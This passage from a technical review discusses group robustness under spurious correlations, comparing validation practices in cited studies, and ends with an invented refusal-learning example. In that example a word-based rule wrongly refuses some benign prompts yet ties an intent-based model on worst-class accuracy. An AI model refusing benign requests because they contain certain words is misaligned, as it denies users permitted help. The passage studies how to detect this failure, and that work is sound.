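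Garg and colleagues tune their tree on accuracy within its own branches. But the spurious correlation has been removed from their validation data for Waterbirds and the coloured digits, which required knowing the groups. Their 86.1% on CelebA is more convincing because its validation images have roughly the same mix of groups as the training images.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain a model's last layer on half of the validation set, giving more weight to errors the model is uncertain about. They choose settings by worst-class accuracy on the other half, which requires only class labels. Without group labels, the method reached 74.5% on MultiNLI, where the classes are balanced, compared with 67.9% for ERM and the 76% to 78% that Group DRO achieved in the studies above.

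In refusal learning, worst-class accuracy can still fail to detect a model's reliance on particular words. In the invented dataset, the word rule gets 90% of harmful prompts and 98% of benign ones right, so its worst-class accuracy is 90%. The intent-based model, which is right 90% of the time in every group, also scores 90%. A developer without group labels would see a tie, and would select the word rule if they broke the tie by average accuracy.
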